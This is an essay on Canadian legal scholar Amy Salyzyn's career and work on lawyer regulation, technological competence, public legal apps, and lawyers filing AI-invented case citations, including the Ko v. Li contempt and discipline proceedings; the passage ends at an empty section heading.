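# Amy Salyzyn: Her Career and Her Work on Legal Ethics, Lawyer Regulation and Legal Technology

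## Career, leadership and the Canadian system of lawyer regulation

Amy Salyzyn is a Canadian legal scholar who studies the ethics and regulation of lawyers and judges, and the technology they use. She is an associate professor in the Common Law Section of the University of Ottawa's Faculty of Law, and she chairs the board of the Canadian Association for Legal Ethics, a national body of academics, lawyers, regulators and judges.

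Much of the demand for Salyzyn's advice comes from the spread of generative AI, which produces text and other content, as ChatGPT does. Canadian courts now receive legal arguments that cite nonexistent decisions, and judges have to decide how far they may use the same tools themselves. Salyzyn's chapter "AI and Legal Ethics" came out in 2021, before most lawyers had tried a chatbot. The Law Society of Ontario, in *Law Society announces 2026 award recipients* (2026), described her as the academic whom lawyers and judges most often ask for guidance on AI. An award citation is weak evidence for that ranking, but she does sit on AI committees for two judicial bodies and on the committee that writes Ontario's civil court rules. Journalists and podcast hosts often interview her, and she writes her own column.

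### From litigation to scholarship

Salyzyn earned her J.D. at the University of Toronto, where she received the Dean's Key on graduating, and joined the bar in 2006. She clerked for the judges of the Court of Appeal for Ontario, the province's highest court, and practised at a small Toronto litigation firm. According to the University of Ottawa's profile *Amy Salyzyn*, her cases there covered contract, tort, securities, employment, administrative law and professional negligence. She later returned to professional negligence in her scholarship, where she treats negligence suits against lawyers as one way judges regulate the profession.

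In the fall of 2011, Salyzyn was a visiting researcher at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto. She earned an LL.M. at Yale before joining the University of Ottawa in 2014. She also holds a J.S.D., a research doctorate in law, from Yale, with a dissertation on how judges regulate lawyers in common law jurisdictions. At Ottawa she teaches torts and upper-year seminars on legal ethics and on AI in the legal profession. She co-wrote the textbook *Understanding Lawyers' Ethics in Canada*, now in its third edition, and is a general editor of *Canadian Legal Practice*, a reference work for practitioners. She also holds a research professorship for work on access to court data.

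### Who regulates Canadian lawyers

A law society is the body that licenses and disciplines lawyers in a Canadian province or territory. Provincial legislatures give the law societies their powers, but lawyers mostly run them, an arrangement Canadians call self-regulation. As the legal ethicist Alice Woolley explained in *Rhetoric and Realities* (2011), lawyers elect the governors from among their peers, and the law society then sets the standards for admission and conduct, and investigates, prosecutes and decides complaints.

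The law societies' national body, the Federation of Law Societies of Canada, publishes a Model Code of conduct. The Model Code is not binding on its own. Each law society may adopt or adapt it, so lawyers in Halifax and Vancouver can work under slightly different rules.

Other common law countries have moved away from this arrangement or never had it. *Unmet Legal Needs*, a 2016 column in Slaw, pointed out that in England and Wales most governors of the two main regulators come from outside the branch of the profession that they regulate. In the United States, the state courts regulate lawyers. Canadian defenders of self-regulation base their case on the independence of the bar. They argue that a lawyer may have to act against the government and cannot do so freely if the government controls the licence. John Pearson, in *Canada's Legal Profession*, writes that self-regulation grew out of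 lawyers' self-interest, and that the profession turned to the independence argument once outsiders pressed it to explain what public interest self-regulation served.

British Columbia's Bill 21 ends the supermajority that elected lawyers held on the province's regulator, and opponents call this an attack on independence. The Slaw column *Our Justice System Is Under Attack* disagrees, because the bill requires the new regulator to protect lawyers' independence and lets judges review its decisions on that basis.

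Judges can also penalize lawyers, independently of the law societies. In a Canadian lawsuit, the loser usually pays part of the winner's legal bill, known as costs, and a judge can order a lawyer to pay costs personally when the lawyer's own misconduct or carelessness has wasted the other side's money. A judge can also find a lawyer in contempt for serious interference with the administration of justice, such as defying an order or deliberately misleading the court, and can impose a fine or jail. Neither penalty itself affects the lawyer's licence, because the law society handles suspension and disbarment.

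Both a judge and the law society can act against a lawyer who misuses generative AI. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in its training material. Case citations follow a very regular pattern of two party names, a year, an abbreviation for the court and a number. A model asked for a precedent can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation and a plausible summary for a case that does not exist. Some tools search a legal database first and write from the results, which reduces the risk but does not remove it, since the model can still misdescribe a real decision. If a lawyer copies an invented case into a factum (the written argument a party files with the court), the judge or the opposing lawyer will probably notice first. The judge can respond immediately, and the law society may open its own investigation months later.

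### Judges as co-regulators

Salyzyn had written about this overlap well before chatbots made it topical, in *The Judicial Regulation of Lawyers in Canada*, published in the Dalhousie Law Journal in October 2014. Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine, ran a long excerpt in its *Thursday Thinkpiece* series in January 2015. Earlier writers had described the profession's response to decades of criticism as "defensive self-regulation". Salyzyn did not dispute this, but she thought it left out the role of judges. She argued that Canadian courts had become increasingly active in regulating lawyers over the same forty years, and that their interventions had made the whole regime more attentive to the public interest.

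The second half of that thesis is more contentious. Judges are former lawyers, and a theory known as "lawyer-judge bias" predicts that they will side with the profession whenever its interests are at stake. Salyzyn responded by pointing to court decisions. From the late 1970s, courts refused to give lawyers special treatment when clients sued them for negligence, and in some areas they widened lawyers' liability. In *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia*, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the rule that only citizens could join the province's bar, which the law society had vigorously defended. In *Black v. Law Society of Alberta*, it struck down two rules aimed at interprovincial law firms, which Alberta's law society had written after a Toronto firm tried to open a branch there. The law society said it was protecting the quality of legal services, but the trial judge found that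 fear of competition was at least part of the motive.

She also gives a slower example, the licensing of paralegals. In 1987 Ontario's Court of Appeal held that the law did not stop a retired police officer's company from representing people charged with traffic offences. Just before the ruling, the law society's leader had promised to "prosecute the hell" out of independent paralegals. Ontario gave the law society power to license paralegals only in May 2007, after further prompting from the same court in 1999 and more government study.

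The sharpest disputes were over conflicts of interest. In *Martin v. Gray* (1990), a junior lawyer had moved from the plaintiff's firm to the defendant's. The Supreme Court held that a "possibility of real mischief" with the former client's confidences was enough to raise a conflict, rejecting a more lenient test that required a probability. In *R. v. Neil*, the Court went further and held that a lawyer may not act directly against the immediate interests of a current client, even on an unrelated matter, unless both clients consent after full disclosure and the lawyer reasonably believes that neither will suffer. Large firms with many corporate clients stood to lose a lot under this rule, and a Canadian Bar Association task force criticized it as "unreasoned, overly broad and contrary to the public interest". The Court reaffirmed the rule in 2013.

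*R. v. Cunningham* (2010) bears most directly on how the two systems fit together. The Supreme Court held that a judge may refuse to let a defence lawyer withdraw over unpaid fees, but only where this is necessary to prevent serious harm to the administration of justice. If the lawyer wants to withdraw for ethical reasons, the judge must allow it. The Court described a division of labour in which judges prevent harm to the trial and law societies discipline lawyers afterwards. Salyzyn thought this division too tidy, because a judge's order to stay prevails even where a law society's code lets an unpaid lawyer withdraw. She called the ruling a "judicial trump card". She made the same criticism of the Court's account of conflicts of interest, where in her view courts and law societies regulate exactly the same conduct, though for different purposes.

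She addressed two objections. The first is that the courts' record is mixed, since judges initially upheld both citizenship requirements and restrictions on lawyers' advertising. She replied that they eventually changed their position and grew bolder with each decade. The second is that judges were using tools that legislators had given them, the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms of 1982 and federal competition law. She conceded that, except on conflicts and withdrawal, it is hard to see how courts could have done most of this without those tools, but replied that they had still chosen to use them for the public's benefit.

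That concession probably weakens her argument more than she allowed. When two county law associations in Ontario set fee schedules for house sales, the federal Competition Bureau pursued them. The judge who first heard the dispute called it premature, and the associations consented to the court orders that ended the practice in 1988. The leading advertising decision came from a case about dentists. This record is strong evidence that law societies yielded to outside pressure, but judges were only one source of that pressure. The cases on conflicts of interest and withdrawal are much better evidence of the judges' influence, because there the courts relied largely on their own powers and overrode positions that the profession preferred. Even in those cases, the courts could act only once a dispute reached them. Judges cannot inspect a law office before something goes wrong, a gap that Salyzyn's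 work on preventing misconduct addresses.

### The Canadian Association for Legal Ethics

The association exists to encourage debate about ethics and professionalism among the people who make, apply and study the rules, and has no power to discipline anyone. Woolley was its president until the federal government made her a judge in Calgary, which the Department of Justice Canada announced on 21 November in *Government of Canada announces judicial appointments in the province of Alberta* (2018). The association then unanimously chose Salyzyn to succeed her, as John Chunn reported the following February in *Ottawa professor named to head legal ethics body* (2019). Salyzyn and Woolley's joint article on how law societies should make decisions in the public interest appeared in the Canadian Bar Review the same year.

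That autumn the directors kept her on as president and also made her chief information officer, with Richard Devlin as chair. Her report to the members, summarised in Law Times' *Canadian Association for Legal Ethics reveals awards and new directors*, covered a new bilingual name, the revival of two annual awards, and the association's part in rewriting the Canadian Judicial Council's *Ethical Principles for Judges*. The Council, the national body of chief justices and associate chief justices, oversees the conduct of federally appointed judges. In 2022 she, Devlin and three others who had been directors in that term published "A Mixed Bag", a critical assessment of the principles.

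She has since become chair of the board. She is also the only Canadian on the board of the International Association of Legal Ethics, and has co-chaired the board of the National Association of Women and the Law. In the United States, she has advised a committee of the National Association of Bar Counsel on entity regulation, the regulation of law firms as well as individual lawyers.

### Court committees, teaching and the Slaw column

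Salyzyn serves on AI committees of the Canadian Judicial Council, the Federal Court and Ontario's Civil Rules Committee, according to the University of Ottawa's *At the Forefront of Law, Ethics, and Technology*. All three bodies have issued rules or guidance relevant to AI. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) published guidelines for courts in October 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Federal Court promised to consult the public before using AI in making its judgments and orders.

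Ontario's Civil Rules Committee writes binding rules, subject to the Attorney General's approval. After lawyers in several North American cases cited authorities that AI had made up, the committee began to require whoever certifies a factum to confirm that its authorities are authentic. The committee's AI subcommittee has since put forward possible rules for AI-generated evidence, and a Toronto lawyers' organisation has questioned how these would fit with existing guidelines and a wider overhaul of the civil rules, as Law Times reported in *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes*. The committee keeps its deliberations and papers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much Salyzyn contributed to any of this.

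Salyzyn has contributed to about 80 professional development and judicial education programs since 2021. The University of Ottawa counts more than 100 sessions for lawyers, judges and tribunal members since 2014, so most of them fall in the years when AI became a practical concern. In 2021, for example, she gave the talk *Technology and the Legal Profession* at an online ethics symposium of the Canadian Bar Association and the Federation of Law Societies.

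In March 2026 the Law Society of Ontario named her one of seven recipients of that year's Law Society Medal, which recognises service to the profession in practice, academia or other roles. The others included a former federal deputy minister of justice and several veteran litigators.

She has written on legal ethics for Slaw for more than a decade. According to the University of Ottawa's *Professor Amy Salyzyn recognized as All Star for leadership in legal ethics*, the Canadian Legal Information Institute, which runs the country's main free database of court decisions, has collected her columns as an e-book, and the Canadian Law Blog Awards named her a "Slaw All Star". The titles on her Slaw author page, *About Amy Salyzyn*, give an idea of her range: "Workplace Misconduct by Canadian Judges", "Regulating Former Judges: Why the Delay?", "Fingers Crossed for a Sandbox!" and "A Taxonomy for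 Lawyer Technological Competence".

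## Research on lawyer regulation, technological competence and access to justice

### Preventing misconduct

A law society usually acts after someone complains, and by then the client may already have lost money or a case. Discipline is slow and seldom gives the client much relief. In her 2013 Slaw column *What if We Didn't Wait?*, Salyzyn asked whether law societies could prevent more of these problems. She added that discipline targets individuals, while many lawyers work in large organisations. Several people may share the blame for a long delay, and a law society may be unable to prove misconduct by any one of them.

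Salyzyn proposed that regulators pay attention to a firm's ethical infrastructure, meaning the policies, procedures and structures that help its lawyers meet their ethical duties. The American law professor Ted Schneyer coined the term. Examples include systems for checking whether new clients pose conflicts of interest with existing ones, billing protocols and template retainer letters. She also includes workplace culture, because written policies achieve little if people at the firm ignore them.

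Her main evidence came from New South Wales. When the Australian state let law firms incorporate and take on outside owners, it also required those firms to have "appropriate management systems". Each firm assessed itself in ten areas, such as negligence, communication and conflicts, and could choose its own remedies. One study found that the firms' complaint rate fell by two-thirds on average after self-assessment. In another, most firms said they had revised their policies or procedures.

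These are large effects, but the studies do not isolate self-assessment as the cause. The firms had chosen to incorporate, and other things about them may have changed at the same time. Salyzyn was research director for the Canadian Bar Association's *Assessing Ethical Infrastructure in Your Law Firm*, a practical guide that also reports that New South Wales firms' self-ratings made little difference to their complaint rates. The Australian researchers concluded that any benefit of self-assessment comes from what people learn by doing it. That is plausible, but the pattern would be the same if something else had reduced complaints.

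The guide, which firms use voluntarily, contains a Canadian version of the self-assessment, also with ten areas. For each area, it gives an objective, questions to ask, suggested practices and further resources. Under competence, for example, a firm asks whether its lawyers meet their deadlines, and the suggested practices include a reminder system for key dates. The guide also covers access to justice and fair hiring, which rarely come up in client complaints.

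Salyzyn wanted law societies to go further. She spoke at a University of Toronto conference in January 2014, and the Canadian Bar Review published her full argument as *What if We Didn't Wait?* (2015). Anand introduced the conference papers in her *Preface* (2015). Salyzyn's case for law society involvement is that there is reason to think Canadian firms' ethical infrastructure could be better, that improving it would help lawyers meet their duties, and that the law societies' existing efforts are poorly placed to improve it. The Australian studies are mostly relevant to the second claim. She proposed that law societies add preventive and educational work with whole firms but keep discipline, since there will always be negligent or dishonest lawyers. She also analysed the decisions a regulator would face in designing this work.

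### From policing to coaching

Salyzyn set this proposal in a longer history in *From Colleague to Cop to Coach* (2017), which traces how law societies have dealt with lawyers' competence after admission and identifies four models.

Under the collegial model, which lasted for most of the twentieth century, lawyers relied largely on one another for guidance. A junior lawyer with a difficult file could telephone a senior lawyer they had never met. Kierstead and Abner found in focus groups that practising lawyers still did this. In the 1970s law societies moved to a policing model. For example, if a lawyer misses the deadline for a lawsuit and the client complains, the law society investigates and may prosecute.

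The coaching model came later and supplements policing. The Legal Services Board's *New ongoing competence report* describes one example, Alberta's Early Intervention Counsel, who takes complaints that do not warrant a sanction and considers how the lawyer's practice could improve. The most recent wave is a hybrid model that combines policing and coaching by regulating whole firms. British Columbia's self-assessment for law firms is a likely example. The Law Society of British Columbia's *Professional Infrastructure Elements and Objectives* sets out eight areas of firm practice, each with an outcome for firms to aim for, which is close to what Salyzyn recommended in 2013.

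She considered the overall change a clear gain for the public, because lawyers' own interests had dominated the older approach. She still had concerns about transparency, expertise and cost. She thought the hybrid model might address them, but that its success in any province would depend on its content and how the law society introduced it.

The concern about expertise had come up in the comments on Salyzyn's Slaw column *Coaching Competence*. She had taken the idea from the surgeon Atul Gawande, who hired a coach and saw his complication rate fall, and she asked whether law societies had the capacity to coach lawyers. A professional coach who works with lawyers replied, "No, they don't", arguing that law societies employ lawyers and that legal skill does not make anyone a good coach. The coach added that training takes about a year and that becoming effective can take five or more years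 of practice. The coach suggested that law societies work with professional lawyer coaches instead, which would bring those coaches business.

The objection is still a good one, and hiring coaches would solve only part of the problem. Salyzyn's column cites a list of features common to coaching, including a relationship not based on authority. Even with a skilled coach, lawyers may be reluctant to describe their weaknesses to a body that can disbar them, unless it keeps coaching separate from discipline.

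### The duty of technological competence

Salyzyn had long argued for a duty of technological competence, and the Canadian Bar Association's guide already included a question about whether a firm's members understood "the technical and ethical aspects of using technology". In October 2019 the Federation of Law Societies created a professional duty by adding commentary to the Model Code saying that lawyers should understand, and be able to use, technology relevant to their practice. Several law societies soon adopted the new wording.

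The duty's wording is very general. Under a pure policing model, lawyers would learn what it means when a law society disciplined someone for breaching it. Salyzyn's 2020 Slaw column *A Taxonomy for Lawyer Technological Competence* offers them guidance in the meantime by describing six kinds of lawyer, each with a label beginning with A. Suppose a three-lawyer firm that handles commercial leases buys an AI contract-review tool that picks out important terms and missing clauses.

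An **automated** lawyer uses technology to work more efficiently. Salyzyn connected this with lawyers' existing duties to serve clients diligently and efficiently and to charge fair and reasonable fees. If a tool cuts six hours of reading to one, a firm will struggle to justify billing for six. She expected some tools to become obligatory in time, as legal databases had. In 2010 an Alberta judge wrote that computerized research was "no longer a matter of choice".

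In Salyzyn's account, an alert lawyer guards against the risks of technology, such as phishing or hidden data in a document. This obligation is based on the duty of confidentiality. Before uploading a lease to a vendor's system, for example, a firm should find out where the vendor stores it and who can read it. When she wrote, no law society rule required particular technical safeguards.

Salyzyn uses the term **avatar** lawyer for one who is competent online, at first mainly on social media and, since the pandemic, in serving clients remotely. She names no specific rule here. For example, a firm that takes in leases through a web portal and discusses them by video has to verify who its clients are.

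Salyzyn thought these three fairly firmly established in 2020. She called the other three "more nascent", and they all concern AI.

An augmented lawyer uses AI for work that calls for judgement, and contract review is one of Salyzyn's examples. She mentions the duty to supervise, without citing a rule for it, and asks what it requires when a lawyer delegates work to a tool whose operation nobody can inspect. A firm that uses AI to review leases has to decide how many a lawyer will still read in full, since the Model Code doesn't specify a number.

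An **acquainted** lawyer knows enough about a technology to represent a client whom it affects. Salyzyn had in mind facial recognition and other algorithmic evidence in court. She again names no rule. The leasing firm might face this issue if a client sued over a clause that the other side's software had missed. Its lawyers would need to know what records to demand and when to hire an expert.

Finally, an **attentive** lawyer watches how police, officials and courts use AI, because it can reinforce discrimination. Salyzyn relies on the duty to "try to improve the administration of justice". This duty hardly applies to buying a contract tool, but if a tribunal began to screen tenants' claims with similar software, the firm's lawyers would have reason to ask whether it treated tenants fairly.

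Salyzyn presented the taxonomy as an initial framework and said that only law society guidance or discipline could settle what the duty requires. It therefore leaves open when a useful tool becomes compulsory and how much checking is enough. It also groups duties of very different force, since a lawyer risks discipline for exposing a client's files but almost certainly not for taking no interest in police algorithms.

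Regulators and professional bodies have since filled in some of the detail. In November 2024, the Canadian Bar Association issued a toolkit on AI ethics, which is listed in the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Guidelines Regarding Lawyers' Use of AI* (2025). Since January 2026, lawyers who take legal aid cases in Ontario have had to confirm every year that they follow the law society's guidance on generative AI, as Legal Aid Ontario announced in its *2026 update to Lawyer Self-Report* (2025).

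### Legal tools for the public

Many Canadians with a legal problem never hire a lawyer, and some turn to an app instead. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Legal Apps and Access to Justice in Canada* summarises an article in which Salyzyn and her Ottawa colleagues Jena McGill and Suzanne Bouclin reported that nobody had comprehensively studied the apps available to Canadians. They inventoried the apps in 2016 and found 35. Salyzyn has updated the inventory three times, most recently with Stroud in *Direct-to-Public Digital Legal Tools in Canada* (2023), which lists 118.

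The inventories listed 88 tools in 2019 and 92 in 2021, but they are a poor measure of growth because the researchers refined their criteria each time and found older tools that they had missed. Tools also disappear quickly. Most of those discussed in the article on the 2016 inventory are gone, including an app that informed people of their rights when police stopped them.

Of the tools on the 2023 list, 46% help people create documents such as wills and court forms, and 42% are designed to answer legal questions. Sixty per cent are completely free, although some of these may earn money from advertising or selling users' data. Salyzyn and Stroud found no tool using generative AI during their review, but learned of several just before they finished the report. They did not test whether the tools gave correct answers.

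In her chapter *AI and Legal Ethics* (2021), which covers AI tools for lawyers and the public, Salyzyn pointed out that a wrong answer can lead someone to lose money or even their liberty. People without legal training cannot easily judge the quality of a legal tool, and it may steer them towards services they do not need, which a lawyer's duties to the client would forbid. Privacy is another concern, because merely using a divorce app reveals something sensitive. Salyzyn cites a large study of mobile apps in which 59.5% did not handle data as their privacy policies said. According to the University of Ottawa, she had already led a project on privacy practices for legal apps, funded by the federal privacy commissioner.

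Only licensed people may practise law, and law societies can prosecute anyone else who does, but this is a blunt way to regulate such tools. An app that explains tenancy law in general terms is probably safe from prosecution, but one that tells a particular tenant to stop paying rent seems much closer to practising law. Developers who took part in the privacy project said that fear of the law societies significantly discouraged innovation. In the chapter, Salyzyn discusses changes to the codes of conduct, proactive measures by law societies and new ways to regulate public tools.

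Salyzyn backed a regulatory sandbox in the Slaw column *Fingers Crossed for a Sandbox!*, written a week before the Law Society of Ontario voted on it in April 2021. In a sandbox, approved providers offer a new service under supervision, without fear of prosecution, while the regulator collects data on how it performs. The law society can then decide whether to let the service continue and whether its own rules need to change. Salyzyn rejected the simpler option of promising to leave technology companies alone, because the law society has a statutory duty to protect the public. She acknowledged that apps will not meet every legal need and that some people lack good internet access. As an example of what apps can do, she cited Upsolve, a free American bankruptcy tool that had helped relieve more than US$250 million in debt.

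Some lawyers objected that sandboxes threaten their livelihoods, as Jordan Furlong had noted in *The Paradigm Shift of Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), a Slaw column on British Columbia's sandbox. Salyzyn replied that a law society does not exist to protect lawyers' incomes and that there was plenty of legal work to go around.

The law society approved a five-year pilot on 22 April. Less than two weeks later, Chris Bentley, a former attorney general of Ontario, raised a different objection in *The Regulatory Sandbox*. Bentley (2021) argued that the plan would extend the law society's style of regulation to entrepreneurs and so reduce access to justice. This is harder to answer than the complaint about incomes, because a tool that had been operating without trouble might now seem to need permission. Salyzyn's column contains a partial reply, that developers already feared the law society without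 a sandbox. The disagreement is over whether a formal route to approval reassures more developers than it deters.

The pilot opened in October 2021 as Access to Innovation. According to the Law Society of Ontario's *Technology Task Force* page, participants that meet the law society's expectations can receive a permit to continue.

### Testing Guided Pathways

Salyzyn's most detailed evidence on public tools comes from family law, where by common estimates 50% to 80% of parties represent themselves. These litigants often name court forms as a major obstacle. Community Legal Education Ontario, a non-profit organisation, offers free online Guided Pathways, which fill in the forms from users' answers to a series of questions. In *Court Form Accessibility*, Salyzyn, Burkell and colleagues (2025) examined whether the Pathways make the forms easier.

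They used a functional literacy framework, which measures whether people can use information to complete a task. A form can use simple words and still be difficult. Most people understand "address", for instance, but may not know whose address the court wants. Copying a landlord's address is much easier than explaining how one calculated a rent reduction. In a 2016 study, Salyzyn, Jacquelyn Burkell and others had rated more than 280 such tasks in four Ontario forms, and later tests with people largely confirmed the ratings.

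In the new study, staff at the non-profit first used the framework to find and revise difficult steps in three Pathways. The researchers then analysed anonymous data from people using the Pathway for Form 8, which a spouse uses to ask the court for a divorce, support, property division or time with children. Finally, they watched 19 undergraduates without legal training think aloud while filling in either the Pathway or the ordinary PDF for a fictional family.

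Between September 2019 and June 2020, the system recorded 1,162 new users, of whom 927 (79.8%) completed the form. Of these, 607 finished in one session. Of the 320 who needed more than one, 284 had stopped during the section about their legal claims. A survey at the end drew 227 replies. Asked what had been most difficult, respondents most often answered "nothing" or something similar.

The completion rate is probably too high because the system recorded only people who left through the formal exit, not those who gave up and closed the browser. People who completed a form may also have made mistakes.

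The interviews help explain why the Pathway is easier. Several students using the PDF ticked a claim for "costs", thinking it covered expenses like moving, when it refers to the legal costs of the case. Others tried to fill in a section meant for the court clerk. The Pathway does not show that section, and it provides definitions, which users often opened. It also uses the phrase "your partner's information" where the PDF refers to the "respondent".

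One student read the Pathway's definition of prejudgment interest and still did not know what it was. People struggled with open-ended questions in both versions because they could not tell which facts mattered legally or how much to write. The Pathway splits these questions into smaller ones, which produced fuller answers but did not remove the uncertainty.

Nineteen students are enough to show where people have trouble, but too few to measure how much the Pathway reduces errors. The students were also not going through a divorce. Salyzyn and her colleagues decided against recruiting real litigants because they would have had to watch people harm their own cases without being able to help. They concluded that other jurisdictions should consider adopting Guided Pathways, and noted the growing interest in using generative AI to draw out people's stories in conversation. The non-profit has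 since explored this, and the Law Society of Ontario (2026) included the non-profit's progress report in course materials that April.

### Apps for Justice and access to court data

With Ocean Avriel and Conor Leggott, Salyzyn also wrote the University of Ottawa's *Access to Justice Legal Apps Challenge Modules*, a five-part mini-course in which high school students design a concept for a legal app. The Ontario Justice Education Network (OJEN) and Ottawa law students adapted it into the Apps for Justice Challenge, which has six one-hour sessions and an optional competition. OJEN's *Introducing the Apps for Justice Challenge* describes a scenario in which a driver injures a cyclist and flees. Students work out what legal problems follow and how technology might help.

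Six classrooms tried the program in spring 2023. OJEN's *Apps for Justice challengers make final pitch* reports that the winning entry, "Law 4 All", came from a team at Marc Garneau Collegiate Institute that had consulted members of their community. The program officially launched in 2024, and OJEN's *Apps for Justice Program* describes the two-day and five-day versions teachers can now choose between.

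Salyzyn's current research program is about court data, which many legal tools need. Developers need court records in bulk to predict how judges will rule, and researchers need them to check whether judges treat people equally. Canadian courts are open to the public in principle, but their records contain a great deal of private information. A divorce file that anyone may read at the courthouse exposes people far more once a company can copy thousands of such files. According to the University of Ottawa, Salyzyn is studying how Canadian institutions define, govern and share court data, and how the law on privacy, copyright, judicial independence and open courts should adapt. She plans workshops with judges, policymakers, data providers and access-to-justice organisations.

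## Lawyers' use of AI: fabricated citations and disclosure rules

### The 2023 argument over disclosure

In June 2023 an American federal judge fined two New York lawyers who had filed a ChatGPT-written brief citing precedents that did not exist. The same month, the chief justices of two trial courts, Manitoba's Court of King's Bench and Yukon's Supreme Court, each issued a practice direction, a published instruction on how parties must conduct their cases. The directions required anyone who used AI in a case to tell the court how or for what purpose they had used it. Law360 Canada asked Salyzyn and Maura Grossman, an American lawyer and computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, what they thought of the requirement.

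Salyzyn understood the courts' concern but doubted that disclosure was the best response. People disagree about what "artificial intelligence" covers, and some common definitions include grammar checkers and the legal databases that lawyers use every day. She also expected companies to build generative AI into word processors and email before long. The directions were also vague about what a lawyer had to disclose. She asked whether explaining how one used a tool meant explaining how the tool works.

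More fundamentally, she could not tell what problem the courts were trying to solve. If they feared invented cases, they could check the citations, which judges have to do anyway before relying on a case. She questioned whether it was any of their business who or what had written the sentences in a submission. Courts probably also feared a flood of AI-written material from self-represented litigants, but she said judges had long dealt with submissions of very uneven quality from such litigants.

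Grossman disagreed about checking citations. She said that judges "can't be expected to check every single citation" in every brief, and that a court may be entitled to a warning because generative AI is prone to inventing things.

They agreed on most other points. Grossman also thought that vague, broad directions could discourage people from using helpful tools such as Grammarly, which assists people who write in a second language. She thought courts could reasonably just remind everyone to verify what they file, as lawyers already have to do. Both saw a role for the profession's regulators. Salyzyn suggested that law societies educate lawyers about AI and add commentary to their conduct rules explaining what the duty of technological competence requires.

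### Four cases

In her June 2025 Slaw column *Straight-Up Made-Up*, Salyzyn reviewed the four reported cases she knew of in which Canadian lawyers had filed problematic material that AI had generated or probably generated.

In *Zhang v. Chen* (February 2024), a family dispute in British Columbia, a lawyer filed an application citing two cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the other side's lawyers could not find them. The lawyer who filed it said she had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases. The judge ordered her to pay costs personally and wrote that generative AI cannot yet replace a lawyer's own expertise. The University of Alberta's *Selected Canadian Legal Decisions and Directives Regarding Generative AI* (2025) reproduces that passage.

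In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), an immigration case, the Federal Court could not locate two of the cases that a lawyer had cited. The lawyer had used a research platform designed for Canadian immigration practitioners, which a commenter on Salyzyn's column identified from the decision as Visto.ai. The platform's output also included a made-up legal test and an irrelevant case. The Federal Court already required lawyers to declare AI-generated content, and this lawyer had not done so. The court held that a costs award was appropriate because the lawyer had concealed the use of AI, but it left open the amount and whether the lawyer should pay personally.

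In *R. v. Chand* (May 2025), a criminal trial in Ontario, the judge noticed that one case in the defence's written submissions appeared to be fictitious. Several citations belonged to unrelated civil cases, and other cases did not support the points the lawyer had cited them for. The judge ordered new submissions and barred the lawyer from using generative AI, or any legal software that contains it, to research them. The judge made no finding that AI had produced the original submissions, and postponed the question of how the lawyer had prepared them until the end of the trial.

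Salyzyn mistakenly described her remaining case, *Ko v. Li*, as a criminal matter too. The motion concerned two estates applications and one family law application, according to Mondaq's *Do You See What I See*. Criminal proceedings against the lawyer came later.

### *Ko v. Li* and the contempt proceedings

Jisuh Lee, a Toronto lawyer with 30 years in practice, was acting for a client with little money. In the spring of 2025, Justice Frederick Myers tried the links in her factum. One led to an unrelated case and another to an error message, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Ontario Court Comments on AI Competency* (2025). Three of the four cases she cited did not exist. In the fourth, the court had decided the opposite of what she claimed, according to Thiele's *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence* (2026).

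Myers ordered Lee to explain why he should not hold her in contempt. She wrote that her staff had used ChatGPT without her knowledge, and then told him that a law student had prepared the factum. On 20 May he ended the proceeding, on condition that she take the training she had promised and not bill her client for the work. In his reasons, which Sookman (2025) reproduces, he said the proceeding had already achieved its purposes and noted its wide press coverage. Salyzyn's column covers events up to this point and repeats Lee's explanation.

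The explanation was false. Lee had written the factum herself, in a hurry. She practised alone, with no associate since 2020 and no law student since mid-2024. When a law society investigator pressed her to name the staff member responsible, she eventually admitted there was none. WeirFoulds' *The Saga of Ko v. Li* reports that she also told Myers in September 2025. Salyzyn could not have known this in June, but she mentioned Lee's dishonesty in her year-end column, Slaw's *Legal Ethics* (2025).

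That October, Myers sent Lee a letter listing specific counts of contempt based on her admissions. In December he referred the case to Ontario's Attorney General and, because Lee had no lawyer, appointed one to advise the court on fair procedure. By 27 January 2026 Lee had hired her own lawyer. The court then renamed the case *His Majesty the King v. Jisuh Lee*, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ko v. Li*, but made no finding of guilt. In July 2026 the Law Gazette reported that the contempt proceedings would take place later that year, and no outcome appears to have been published since.

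The law society's case finished first. On 16 July 2026 the Law Society Tribunal, which hears discipline cases in Ontario, suspended Lee for six months and ordered her to pay the law society $10,000. Salyzyn thought this was Canada's first suspension of a lawyer over AI misuse (Mach, 2026, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied*). The suspension is a poor guide to what an honest lawyer would face for the same factum. The tribunal called Lee's reliance on the fake cases reckless but was "extremely troubled" by her repeated lies, according to a summary of its reasons (Mach, 2026, *'Out of character'*). It added that using AI to help draft a factum is not misconduct in itself.

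### Why lawyers keep doing it

Many lawyers regard fabricated citations as plain carelessness, since anyone who tries to read an invented case will find that it doesn't exist. Salyzyn agreed, but thought AI made such carelessness much more likely.

One reason is that ChatGPT looks like a search engine. People expect a search bar to return real results or none, but a language model can produce a plausible answer whether or not a real one exists. Its mistakes are also unpredictable and can appear in an otherwise accurate response. Salyzyn concluded that better tools may in some ways be riskier, because users who keep seeing correct answers stop expecting wrong ones. Lawyers have also learned to treat polished writing as a sign of quality, since weak factums written by people tend to read badly and cite little. AI can produce polished, hyperlinked text for an argument with no basis.

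Her last reason was ease of access. Lawyers once had to buy AI tools from a vendor and presumably learned something about them first, while anyone can use ChatGPT for free. *Hussein* fits this reasoning poorly, because the lawyer in that case used a professional platform made for the field and still filed citations it had fabricated.

She also borrowed the term "verification drift" from Armin Alimardani, who suggested that users start out cautious but check less and less as they come to trust what they are reading, partly because the errors appear in confident, well-written and mostly accurate text. His evidence comes from students, some of whom failed to follow instructions on responsible AI use even after training and feedback, and he offered drift as one possible explanation.

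Drift does not obviously describe the conduct of the lawyers in *Zhang* and *Ko v. Li*, who both said they had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases. Lee's claim should be treated with some caution, but the tribunal accepted that she had almost no experience with AI. A timely warning might have prevented either lawyer's mistake. If drift is common among lawyers who have already heard the warnings, repeating them will help much less.

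### Harms and remedies

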